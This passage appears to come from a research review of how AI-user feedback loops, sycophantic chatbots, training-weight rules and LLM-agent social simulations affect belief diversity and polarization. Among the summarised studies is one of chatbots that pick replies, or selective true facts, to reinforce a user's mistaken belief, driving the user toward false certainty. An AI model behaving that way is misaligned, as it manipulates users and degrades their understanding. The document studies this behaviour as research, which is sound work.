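In an example with ten users and both trust levels at 0.3, one user makes a single measurement. The AI counts it at 0.3 of its value. Each user then counts the AI's belief at 0.3, so the measurement adds 0.09 to each user's confidence, including that of the user who made it. When the users report back, the AI adds another 10 × 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.27. The next trip around the loop adds 0.243, and the one after that about 0.219. Including the first 0.3, these amounts add up to 3, so the AI eventually treats one measurement as if it were three.

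With twelve users, the second trip adds 12 × 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.324, which is more than the original 0.3. The third adds about 0.35, and the total grows without limit.

Each trip multiplies the old confidence by

R = (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

which is 0.9 for ten users and 1.08 for twelve. Qiu and colleagues show that beliefs converge on the truth if R is at most 1 and lock in to a false value if it is greater. They also ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values. With R at 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0 it still did, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong number.

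Above the threshold, recirculated confidence grows exponentially, while fresh evidence accumulates at a steady rate. With twelve users, recirculated confidence grows by 8% per trip around the loop. Each trip takes two rounds, so this confidence doubles about every 18 rounds. The earliest measurements have been around the loop most often and carry the most weight, so later measurements cannot correct their errors.

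The theorem seems to have a misprint, with the private estimate μ̂_i where it should have the aggregate belief ν̂_i. As printed, μ̂_i has no chance of converging on μ above the threshold. But μ̂_i is the average of an agent's own measurements, so it converges on μ whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the appendix measures the error of ν̂_i, and the theorem makes sense with ν̂_i in place of μ̂_i. The two-agent version of the confidence equation has a similar slip, using the listener's own earlier confidence where the general version uses the other agent's.

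In the theorem, "false" means only that the belief never becomes exactly right. The equations imply that with twelve users the final belief is about as accurate as an average over the first 52 rounds, however long they keep measuring. With a hundred users at the same trust levels, R is 9, and the final belief is about as accurate as an average over two rounds. Those rounds include more than 500 measurements for the twelve users but only about 200 for the hundred, so the larger group ends up less accurate. In both cases the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate that may be only slightly off. The model assumes that users' measurement errors are independent, so the error would be larger if users shared a misconception.

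With 100 users, any trust levels above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues add in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. For example, if an AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and R would equal λ₂, however many users there were. The group would then stay below the threshold as long as users discounted the AI's answers at all. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either trust level for a real chatbot. They also leave out forces that counteract the feedback between the AI and its users, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

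### What the model implies for possible rules

The paper does not test any diversity rules, but its equations allow some deductions about them.

Adding people to the feed raises R if they also use the AI. Choosing them for their opinions doesn't lower R, because opinions do not appear in the formula. A feed balanced between the two sides of a question would change where the group's belief starts, and above the threshold the group would then become certain of something near the midpoint. People who never consult the AI have a λ₂ of zero, so they add nothing to R, and the AI can still learn from what they know. Their evidence makes the AI's belief more accurate when R is below the threshold. Above it, their evidence arrives at a steady rate like everyone else's, and the loop eventually outweighs it.

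Reducing trust works better because R depends on the product of the two trust levels. Halving both to 0.15 cuts R to a quarter and raises the size of the largest group that stays below the threshold from 11 users to 44. However, everyone also discounts other people's genuine measurements. At zero trust there is no loop, but each user has only their own measurements.

A second model suggests that distrust may not be enough when the AI chooses its answers to please the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each up to 100 rounds long, at each level of sycophancy. In each round the user states an opinion, and a sycophantic chatbot gives whichever reply most strengthens it. Users who believed the chatbot was impartial almost never reached 99% confidence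 in a falsehood if it was impartial, but did so half the time if it was always sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users also helped, but even those who knew the chatbot's strategy and reasoned perfectly about how sycophantic it was remained vulnerable.

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, more fresh evidence does not change the threshold. If everyone measured twice as often, all the confidences would double and R would stay the same. However, the belief that locks in would be more accurate, especially if the extra measurements came early. To keep up with the loop indefinitely, twelve users would have to increase their measurements by about 4% every round.

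Fresh evidence does seem to help people more than contradiction does. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot a guess, h*, and gets back an example, d₁, that the chatbot generated from the same guess. If the user treats the example as independent evidence, then on average over many users

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

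where d₀ is what they knew beforehand and h is any hypothesis. The population has learned nothing, yet as the examples accumulate, each individual grows more certain of the guess they happened to start with.

An experiment with 557 people tested this. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds they told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule. When the chatbot picked sequences that contradicted the guess, 14.1% did. When it ignored the guess and used random even numbers, 29.5% did. More participants dropped out of this last group than out of either of the others, which may inflate its result but is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference from the unmodified chatbot. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from politics. Still, a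 diversity rule that assigns an opponent resembles the contradicting chatbot, whose users found the rule only about half as often as those who received independent examples.

The most effective rule in the lock-in model is to discount what has been heard before, and it works better when users apply it than when the AI does. If the AI leaves out a user's own past reports when it replies to that user, the user's belief still returns through the other users, who have absorbed it from the AI. With twelve users, R falls only from 1.08 to 11 × 0.09 = 0.99. If users instead reported to the AI only what they had measured themselves, nothing would circulate, and R would be zero at any level of trust. For a real chatbot, this would mean training on what people knew before they consulted it, which is hard because posts rarely record which of their claims came from a chatbot. The agents on Moltbook have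 a similar problem when they save a note without its source.

How often the AI updates matters less. If it updated every ten rounds instead of every round, the group would collect more evidence before the feedback loop dominated. But each update would still multiply old confidence by R, so above the threshold the belief would still lock in, though later and more accurately.

### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

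Qiu and colleagues also looked for lock-in among agents that express beliefs in words. They had the language model GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority they consult. The topics were four claims from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One claim was that population decline is good for future generations, and another was that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

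In each round, the authority received the agents' beliefs and gave its own. The agents, instructed to trust it to varying degrees, then restated their beliefs in under ten words. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rated every belief from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. This result held in eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

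This shows that a group of agents can converge without new evidence, but the feedback loop may not be the reason. The same model played everyone, so its own leanings (the base-model prior) could have pulled all the agents to one side. A run in which the authority ignored the agents' beliefs would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The prompts also described the authority as an expert and required agents to take an unambiguous stance, which probably discouraged them from staying in the middle. Lock-in means that new evidence can't dislodge a belief, and the simulation didn't test for this because it introduced no new evidence.

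In an earlier version of the simulation, simulated users asked a tutor questions and then updated a shared list of 100 statements, which the tutor could read. Research integrity took over the entire list in one of three runs, and the thalamus, a part of the brain, took it over in another. The list could hold only 100 statements, so each addition pushed out one that the users had ranked low. When the researchers removed this limit, the takeovers stopped. They dropped the design because the limit, more than the feedback loop, seemed to be the cause. An agent with a small notes file could narrow in the same way even if its feed were varied.

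### Evidence from a year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a free website. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the rest. They sorted the concepts into a tree of clusters, with narrow subjects inside broader ones. Most of the analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

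Their main measure, lineage diversity, takes two concepts at random from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If f is that cluster's share of the whole tree, and the tree has M concepts, then

D = 1 − log E[1/f] / log M

where E is the average over pairs. D is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

Diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4, but diversity among moral, political and religious concepts rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rise was statistically significant on three of the paper's six measures. People may have found new uses for the chatbot or moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the paper does not settle on an explanation. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall with use among heavy users. People who found the chatbot repetitive may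 have stopped using it, which would distort the figures for light users.

They then checked whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which had presumably learned from more recent human writing. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. The main measure bent downward at all three switches, but for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch the result depended on the measure, and one pointed upward. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

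The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped. A new version could change what people ask about for reasons unrelated to the loop, for example by being better at some tasks. The measures also cover which subjects people raise but not which side they take, so the data are evidence about topic diversity and provide very little evidence about entrenched beliefs.

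### Giving some groups extra weight

In the lock-in model, the AI gives equal weight to every user. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at MIT, Columbia and Dartmouth, examines what happens when the weights differ. Its model lets a designer give more weight to an under-represented group, which is a common form of diversity rule.

Each person i starts with one noisy measurement and never gets another. From then on, people update their beliefs x_i by listening to one another and to the AI, whose output is a:

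a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i x_i(t)

x_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij x_j(t) + β_i a(t)

Here α_i is the weight of person i in the AI's training data, β_i is how much that person relies on the AI, and T_ij is how much attention person i gives to person j. The number ρ is the share of its previous output that the AI keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually agrees on a single value. The learning gap is the distance between that value and the plain average of the original measurements, which is the best value they could agree on.

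The model has two groups, a majority and a minority, and people mostly listen to their own group. Even without an AI, this gives the majority too much influence. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its measurements should get 67% of the weight, but they get 76% when links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority is twice as large as the minority and supplies more than 80% of an AI's training weight, people learn less well than they would with no AI, and that the gap widens as the groups become more segregated.

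Giving the minority extra weight can correct the imbalance or overcorrect it. The table applies the paper's formula to a case where the minority, a third of the population, gets 60% of the training weight. Everyone relies on the AI for 10% of their belief, and the AI keeps half of its previous output at each update. The ideal figure is 67% in every row.

| Links within groups, compared with links between them | Majority's influence without the AI | Majority's influence with the AI |
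|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 67% | 62% |
| 5 times as likely | 76% | 66% |
| 50 times as likely | 80% | 51% |

When the groups mix freely, there is nothing to correct, so the extra weight does harm. At moderate segregation, it nearly cancels the majority's advantage. At extreme segregation, the AI is almost the only link between the groups, and the consensus moves towards the AI's own training weights, which give the majority only 40%. The same rule can therefore help one society and mislead another, but for any single society whose structure the designer knows, some range of weights avoids harm.

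The paper's main theorem concerns a designer who does not know how segregated people are or how much they rely on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of weights improve learning in every case the designer has to allow for, but if it updates too fast, practically none do. The proof shows that the threshold for ρ, the share of its previous output that the AI keeps, is at least one half, so an AI that keeps less than half always updates too fast. Fast updating is risky because the AI closely tracks beliefs that group loyalties and its own earlier answers have already distorted. However, the theorem's standard is demanding. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the weights must work across a range of segregation that extends beyond 40 times, and for any level of reliance on the AI. Weights that fail this test could still improve learning in most realistic societies.

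The last results compare a single AI for all topics with several local ones. Suppose there are two topics and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. For example, hospital staff might know about local health and factory workers about local jobs. Each topic has its own local AI, which learns only from the group that knows that topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the single AI must use the same weights for both. Giving the hospital staff 70% of the weight might suit the health topic, but it leaves only 30% for the factory workers on the jobs topic.

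Part of this advantage comes from the model's assumptions. Uninformed people start with a belief of zero instead of no belief, so including them always moves the answer away from the truth. The model also assumes that someone can tell which group knows about which topic, and that the group's errors are random. A local AI trained on a community with a shared misconception would repeat that misconception. Where those assumptions hold, though, a diversity rule that brought every group's opinion into every topic would make the AI less accurate.

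## Networks of language-model agents shown opposing instead of similar opinions

In the lock-in model, every agent combines opinions by a fixed formula. A language-model agent instead reads opinions in words, which may persuade it, have no effect or push it the other way. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) restarted the same agents with the same opinions and changed only which neighbours they read. Reading opposing opinions made the group less polarized, but agents still ended up resembling their neighbours.

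### A simulated month of discussion

Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In the original, 50 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discuss one topic, such as euthanasia, for 30 simulated days. Each agent has an age, a gender, an education level, personality traits and a belief between −2 (strong opposition) and 2 (strong support). The network is fixed, so agents never choose whom to follow. The main tests use a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

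Each day has four steps.

1. The agent reads the opinions of some of its neighbours. In the original design, these are neighbours whose beliefs are within 2 points of its own.
2. It summarises the day's opinions in its short-term memory.
3. It merges the summary into its long-term memory, a compressed history of earlier days.
4. The program reminds it of its previous opinion, and it reflects and then reports a new opinion and a new number.

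Two points is half the scale, so "similar" is loose here. A neutral agent can read everyone, and an agent at 1 can read a neighbour at −1. The rule mostly affects agents at the ends of the scale, since an agent at 2 never reads anyone below 0.

### Polarization and neighbour correlation

Both teams measure polarization as the variance of beliefs:

P = (1/N) Σ (v_i − v̄)²

where v_i is the belief of agent i, v̄ is the average belief and N is the number of agents. P is 0 if everyone agrees and 4 if half the agents are at each end of the scale. If the agents are spread evenly over the five whole numbers from −2 to 2, it is 2. A group that unanimously holds an extreme and false belief also scores 0, so low polarization doesn't rule out an entrenched bias.

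Neighbour correlation is the correlation, across all agents, between an agent's belief and the average belief of its neighbours. It is close to 1 when agents' beliefs track those of their neighbours, 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when agents tend to differ from their neighbours. Both teams treat a rise in it as a sign of an echo chamber, in the loose technical sense.

In the original simulation on the scale-free network, polarization rose by 0.584 and neighbour correlation by 0.670. Sarangi and colleagues' reproduction came close, with average rises of 0.590 and 0.579 over five runs. The results matched less well on other networks. On a network with random connections, for example, polarization rose by 0.936 in the original and 0.460 in the reproduction. When Sarangi and colleagues reran the original code, it also differed from the original results by similar amounts.

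### Similar, random and opposing neighbours

For the exposure test, Sarangi and colleagues kept the scale-free network and changed only the first step of the day, when agents read neighbours with similar beliefs, neighbours chosen without regard to belief, or neighbours with distant or opposing beliefs. Polarization started at 2.13, and the changes they report imply that neighbour correlation started at about −0.20.

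| Neighbours shown | Final polarization | Change | Final neighbour correlation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.722 | +0.59 | 0.382 | +0.58 |
| Random | 2.431 | +0.30 | 0.447 | +0.64 |
| Opposing | 1.796 | −0.34 | 0.412 | +0.61 |

Random exposure still polarized the agents, but only about half as much as similar exposure. The preference for similar neighbours therefore explains only about half of the original rise in polarization. Only opposing exposure reversed that rise. Even then the agents were far from agreement, since their opinions had a variance of 1.8, close to that of an even spread across the scale.

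Each rule was run only five times. In later experiments with the same model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.07 to 0.15 for polarization and 0.02 to 0.11 for neighbour correlation. If runs in the exposure test varied by similar amounts, the effect of opposing exposure on polarization is much too large to be due to chance, and the effect of random exposure is probably real. The three neighbour correlations are too close together to rank.

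### Why neighbours still resembled one another

Opposing exposure reduced polarization without reducing neighbour correlation. A toy example with four agents in two connected pairs shows how this can happen. One pair has beliefs of 2 and −1, and the other has 1 and −2. The variance is 2.5, and the neighbour correlation is −0.8 because each agent disagrees with its neighbour.

Each agent now reads its opposing neighbour and moves halfway towards it. The first pair meet at 0.5 and the second at −0.5. The variance falls to 0.25, but the neighbour correlation rises to 1 because each agent has the same belief as its neighbour. If the pairs had ended at 2 and −2, the variance would have been 4 and the correlation would still have been 1. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how far apart the two camps are.

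When agents persuade their neighbours, they become more alike, even when the opinions they exchange are opposed. Sarangi and colleagues similarly suggest that opposing views may have created new agreement within neighbourhoods. Neighbours also ended up closer in absolute terms with opposing exposure. Half the average squared gap between neighbours' opinions, which both papers call global disagreement, finished at 1.557, compared with 2.228 with similar exposure.

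A platform that judged the opposing rule only by whether connected accounts agree would conclude that it had failed, even though it had made opinions less extreme. The agents in this test also don't seem to have been in an echo chamber in Nguyen's strict sense, because their opinions shifted when they read opposing ones.

### Reactions to a single post

Random exposure should have drawn agents together if they moved towards the average of what they read. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) reports how three models reacted to single posts about remote work, on a scale from −1 to 1. When agents read a post from their own side that was more moderate than their own view, they became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases. After a post from the other side, they moved further towards their own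 side in 27% of cases with a DeepSeek model, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. Reactions like these could explain why agents polarize even with a mixed feed.

The distance between opinions also mattered. Agents were most likely to change their opinion when it differed from the author's by 0.4 to 0.6, or about a quarter of the scale. At the largest possible gap, GPT-4o-mini changed its opinion in 24% of cases and GPT-4.1-mini in only 8%. This suggests that a diversity rule should choose moderately different posts over diametrically opposed ones. Yet Sarangi and colleagues got their largest reduction in polarization from distant or opposing neighbours. Their agents read opinions every day for a month and remembered them, whereas the agents described first had no memory and followed instructions that set how stubborn they were. Either difference could explain the conflict.

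A dismissive tone made opposing posts less persuasive. The same team showed agents who disagreed with remote work a post in favour of it, with or without an added sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. The share who moved towards the author's position was 53% without the sentence and 27% with it. A quota based only on a post's position would count both versions equally.

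Opposition can also be too extreme. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, added "contrarian" agents that always took the most extreme position against the majority of their neighbours. If the neighbours leaned slightly one way, at 0.1, the contrarian posted at −1. This helped when other agents were deliberately spreading extreme views, but without them it could increase polarization, because it showed extreme posts to moderate agents. The contrarians' own extreme beliefs also count towards the variance. Showing agents random posts from earlier in the simulation seemed to work better. Sarangi and colleagues' opposing rule selects from opinions that neighbours already hold instead of inventing extreme ones.

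Wang and colleagues had already tried a more targeted rule. When an agent expressed a polarized view, their "active nudge" showed it an opposing opinion from another agent. Both polarization and neighbour correlation ended lower than without the nudge. But a "passive nudge", which showed agents with extreme views remarks such as "Issues are rarely black and white", also reduced both. Since those remarks contain no opposing argument, the active nudge may have worked partly because agents took it as a hint to be more moderate.

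How much agents read may matter as well as what they read. In the first Safarpoor Dehkordi study, a recommender that favoured accounts close in both opinion and network position raised final polarization from 0.64 to 0.76 when it showed each post to extra readers. When the team stopped that simulation at the same total number of exposures as the run without a recommender, polarization was 0.72, so about a third of the increase came from agents reading more. A similar effect could have influenced the three-way exposure test, because an agent surrounded by allies has few opposing neighbours to read.

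### An agent's own earlier opinion

Wang and colleagues remind each agent of its previous opinion every day. Sarangi and colleagues tested whether the reminder matters, using a looser, Twitter-like environment in which agents post, reply, repost and like. They removed the reminder from some agents. They also replaced the two-stage memory with a simpler one that stores observations without the explicit daily summary and long-term consolidation. They ran each version with GPT-4o-mini and with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Polarization again started at 2.13.

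| Memory | Reminder of own opinion | Polarization, GPT-4o-mini | Neighbour correlation, GPT-4o-mini | Polarization, Qwen | Neighbour correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Yes | 2.990 | 0.411 | 2.605 | −0.110 |
| Two-stage | No | 2.695 | 0.295 | 2.485 | −0.114 |
| Simple | Yes | 2.641 | 0.193 | 2.437 | 0.034 |
| Simple | No | 2.391 | 0.120 | 2.298 | 0.033 |

With GPT-4o-mini and the two-stage memory, the reminder raised final polarization from 2.695 to 2.990. That increase is about as large as the difference between random and similar neighbours in the exposure test, although the two environments differ. Removing the reminder and simplifying the memory together cut the rise in polarization by about 70%, from 0.86 to 0.26, without any diversity rule.

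Sarangi and colleagues describe the reminder as an anchor. Agents that received it changed their belief by an average of 0.100 points per step, compared with 0.238 for those that did not. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that the two-stage memory strengthens this pattern by compressing many exposures into a coherent story about what the agent believes.

A diversity rule that covers only the feed leaves the agent's stored opinion in place. An opposing post may appear in the context once, but the agent's own opinion returns every day. It adds no new evidence, much like the reports that return to their authors in the lock-in model. Two agents with equally varied feeds could therefore end up with different opinions because one has a file of its past opinions, and an inspector who checked only the feeds would miss this cause.

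Removing the anchor may also make agents easier to mislead, since they change their minds more often. The discussions had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the less anchored agents responded better to evidence. Someone designing a diversity rule would most need to know whether the reminder weakens the effect of opposing posts. This is still unknown because Sarangi and colleagues varied exposure and memory separately.

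### Several topics at once

*MTOS* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing topic diversity. It extended Wang and colleagues' framework so that 50 agents could hold opinions on several topics. The agents ran on Qwen-2.5 7B, another small Alibaba model, for 30 rounds. In each round, the model recommended one topic to each agent, taking into account the topic's popularity and how often the agent had already discussed it.

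The variance of beliefs fell by 1.57 with one topic and by 1.19 with several unrelated topics. Neighbour correlation rose by 0.60 with one topic and 0.48 with several. Zuo and colleagues conclude that unrelated topics reduce echo chambers by dividing agents' attention. But opinions converged in both cases, so topic diversity slowed the spread of agreement here and did not reverse polarization. In Wang and colleagues' own single-topic simulation, which used GPT-4o-mini, the variance had risen.

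Adding topics also meant that agents had fewer conversations about each one, perhaps ten in 30 rounds if there were three topics. Any convergence would look slower with a third of the conversations, so a fair comparison would give the main topic the same number of discussions in both cases. In one version of the simulation, agents spoke only to neighbours whose average belief across all topics was within 0.1 of their own, and adding topics let them talk to more neighbours with opposing views. An agent at 2 on tax and −2 on housing has the same average as an agent with the opposite views, so the two could talk even though they disagreed completely on both topics.

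Opinions converged faster when positions on a second topic aligned closely with those on the first, and stayed more varied when they conflicted. Adding posts about deregulation to a feed about tax cuts could therefore speed up agreement.

Zuo and colleagues' results for individual mechanisms are harder to interpret. They credit the full system with keeping neighbour correlation low, but the correlation rose by 0.48 in the full system and by only 0.16 when they removed the mechanism for choosing topics. This is probably because opinions had almost merged without that mechanism. Their variance fell by 1.99, and once nearly everyone agrees, neighbour correlation reflects only the small differences that remain. The researchers also list a single random seed, so some of the differences between these results may be due to chance.

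### Sensitivity to the model and the design

The three-way exposure test used one main model, GPT-4o-mini, and one network. The memory experiments show that the choice of model matters. Agents running on Qwen polarized somewhat, but with the two-stage memory, the correlation between neighbours' opinions stayed negative. The agents became more extreme without becoming more like their neighbours, which suggests that much of the shift came from the model's own tendencies. An opposing feed might have less effect on such agents, but Sarangi and colleagues did not run the exposure test with Qwen.

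*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that, across 595 simulation runs, the effect of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, depended on the model's own tendencies. Testing each setting separately can therefore be misleading about how the settings work together.

Prompts can also produce the result that a simulation is meant to test for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed 576 simulation studies and found that about half of the prompts constrained agents in ways that predetermined the outcome. Leading models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65% of cases. An agent that recognises a study of echo chambers may act out the behaviour it associates with them. When the researchers repeated five well-known types of experiment under stricter conditions, the reported group effects often disappeared or reversed. They were mainly concerned with whether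 such simulations represent human society. That matters less here because this report is about AI systems, but an agent playing a part in an experiment may still react differently from one reading a real feed.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed one design choice at a time in a simulated social network of 100 GPT-5.2 agents, with 30 runs per condition. Each agent had a fixed stance on AI regulation, so the audit measured who interacted with whom and could not detect changes in belief. Starting with a slightly higher share of links within camps raised the share of interactions within camps from 46% to 54%, which moved the network from mostly mixed to mostly separated. That share also varied from 69% to 76% depending on which camp held the best-connected positions.

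The length of the memory window and the probability that an agent was active made no significant difference. The memory result doesn't contradict the results on anchoring, since memory can't anchor a belief that the experimenters have already fixed. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten slightly raised the same-camp share of interactions, from 54% to 57%, whereas a diversity rule would aim to lower it.

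## A simulated social platform that promotes posts from the other side

Sarangi and colleagues found that reading opposing opinions made agents less polarized, but the agents in their exposure test could not choose their neighbours. Users of a social platform choose whom to follow, and much of their feed comes from those accounts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a platform where agents make that choice. Promoting posts from the opposing party barely changed whom they followed.

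### How the platform works

The platform has 500 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each plays a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and has that person's age, income, education, religion, party and ideology. A language model added an occupation and hobbies to produce a short biography.

A run lasts 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns per agent. At each step the program picks a random agent, which can write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow another account. The agent's timeline has ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five from accounts it doesn't. Among the second five, posts that already have many reposts are more likely to appear.

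Larooij and Törnberg tested six interventions. Four of them change how the program picks posts, but only for the five posts from unfollowed accounts, which make up half of the timeline. The researchers made every intervention stronger than a commercial platform would plausibly accept, and they treat the results as upper bounds. The results don't seem to be an upper bound for a diversity rule, though, because a rule that covered the whole feed might do more.

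The study measures who follows and reposts whom. It doesn't measure beliefs, so an intervention could moderate the agents' opinions without affecting any of the results.

### The platform without interventions

The E–I index (for external and internal) measures how often ties cross party lines:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

where E is the number of ties between members of different groups and I is the number within groups. The index is −1 if all ties are within groups and +1 if all are across them. With two parties of equal size, following accounts at random would give about 0. The average over five baseline runs was −0.84, which means that only 8% of ties crossed party lines.

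Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of accounts had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one account has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

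Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their baseline includes a simple one, which favours popular posts in half of the timeline. The chronological intervention tests the claim better because it fills those five places with the newest posts instead. Party sorting did not fall under this intervention, so popularity ranking can't have been its main cause. The Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51, so the ranking was responsible for much of the inequality in follower counts.

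### Results of the six interventions

| Intervention | E–I index | Followers of the top account | Link between partisanship and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −0.84 | 203 | Weak (0.11 for followers) |
| Newest posts first | Not improved | 56 | Stronger |
| Fewer highly reposted posts | No measurable change | 132 | No measurable change |
| More posts from the opposing party | Little change | 188 | Little change |
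| More posts with empathy and reasoning | −0.74 | 168 | Much weaker |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | 190 | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | Little change | 192 | Little change |

The third intervention, the diversity rule, boosted posts by authors from the other party, with larger boosts for authors who were further away politically. Agents kept reposting and following their own side.

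Chronological order spread attention most widely, but it also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more among ordinary ones, but did not test this.

The intervention that promoted empathy and reasoning ("bridging attributes") ranked posts with a text-scoring tool called Perspective API. It selects posts by tone, so it can promote posts from either side. The index of −0.74 means that 13% of ties crossed party lines, up from 8%. But agents also followed fewer accounts, 5.9 on average instead of 6.9, so for every 100 agents, ties across party lines rose from about 55 to 77 and ties within parties fell from about 635 to 513. Most of the change in the index came from the added ties across party lines, and the rest came from the drop in ties within parties.

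Even this improvement could be due to chance. The five baseline runs ranged from −0.89 to −0.74, so one run without any intervention did as well as the bridging average. If the bridging runs varied as much as the baseline runs, a single comparison would show a gap of 0.10 by chance about one time in 40. The probability that the best of six interventions would show such a gap by chance is probably above one in ten.

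Bridging also concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts and made the distribution of followers slightly more unequal than in the baseline. The top account had fewer followers, but its share of all follows hardly fell because agents followed fewer accounts overall.

Hiding biographies made little difference to party sorting. Agents could apparently find accounts on their own side without them, probably because the posts showed which side an account was on.

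### Why exposure alone left the network unchanged

The share of new ties that cross party lines depends on how many opposing posts an agent sees and how often it engages with them:

share across party lines = n_o a / (n_o a + n_s s)

Here n_o and n_s are the numbers of opposing and same-side posts in the timeline, and a and s are the rates at which the agent engages with opposing and same-side posts, respectively, and then follows the author. If three posts in ten come from the other side, and the agent engages with them a fifth as often as with posts from its own side, the share is 0.6/7.6, or about 8%, as in the baseline.

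If a rule raises the number of opposing posts to five and the agent's habits stay the same, the share doubles to 17% and the index rises to −0.67. The share stays at 8% only if the agent becomes less than half as likely to engage with each opposing post. More exposure should therefore have changed the network somewhat, unless agents also became more selective.

They could easily do so, because an agent picks from the whole timeline and needs only one post that suits it. Five of the ten posts still came from accounts it followed, which mostly belonged to its own party. Agents also find new authors through those accounts' reposts, as Larooij and Törnberg explain. The network could therefore keep growing within each party even if opposing posts filled the other five places. Since the agents' choices did not change, removing the rule would return their timelines to roughly what they were before.

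Nyhan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Facebook, where users who saw fewer like-minded posts became less likely to react to any given post from the other side.

These agents were not necessarily in an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, because an agent can ignore a post without distrusting it. For example, a model playing a committed Republican may treat a Democrat's argument as reasonable and still not repost it because its character wouldn't.

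Tone may explain why bridging appeared to do better than promoting opposing posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that a dismissive sentence makes an opposing post much less persuasive to agents, and a rule that chooses posts only by party can promote many dismissive ones.

### Whether peer feeds narrow agents at all

A diversity rule can prevent narrowing only if the feed causes that narrowing. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) compared agents that read one another's posts with agents that read none. They fixed their design and analysis before looking at the results.

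Each trial has 12 agents with different personas, six on each side of a question about platform policy, such as whether platforms should label AI-generated content. In each of six rounds, every agent writes a post of up to 180 characters, reports its position and votes on up to five posts by others. In the control condition, agents see only the topic. In the peer-feed condition, each agent also sees five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. Two further conditions add hostile accounts. Seven open-weight models, four topics and four random seeds give 112 combinations, each run under all four conditions, for 448 trials.

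The researchers measured similarity of wording by counting the words in each agent's last post, giving more weight to words few agents used, and comparing every pair of agents. The measure runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. The peer feed raised similarity by 0.008 in the four main models and 0.011 in three larger ones. Both increases are tiny, though very unlikely to be due to chance. Similar wording also doesn't imply agreement, since two agents can use the same words to argue opposite sides.

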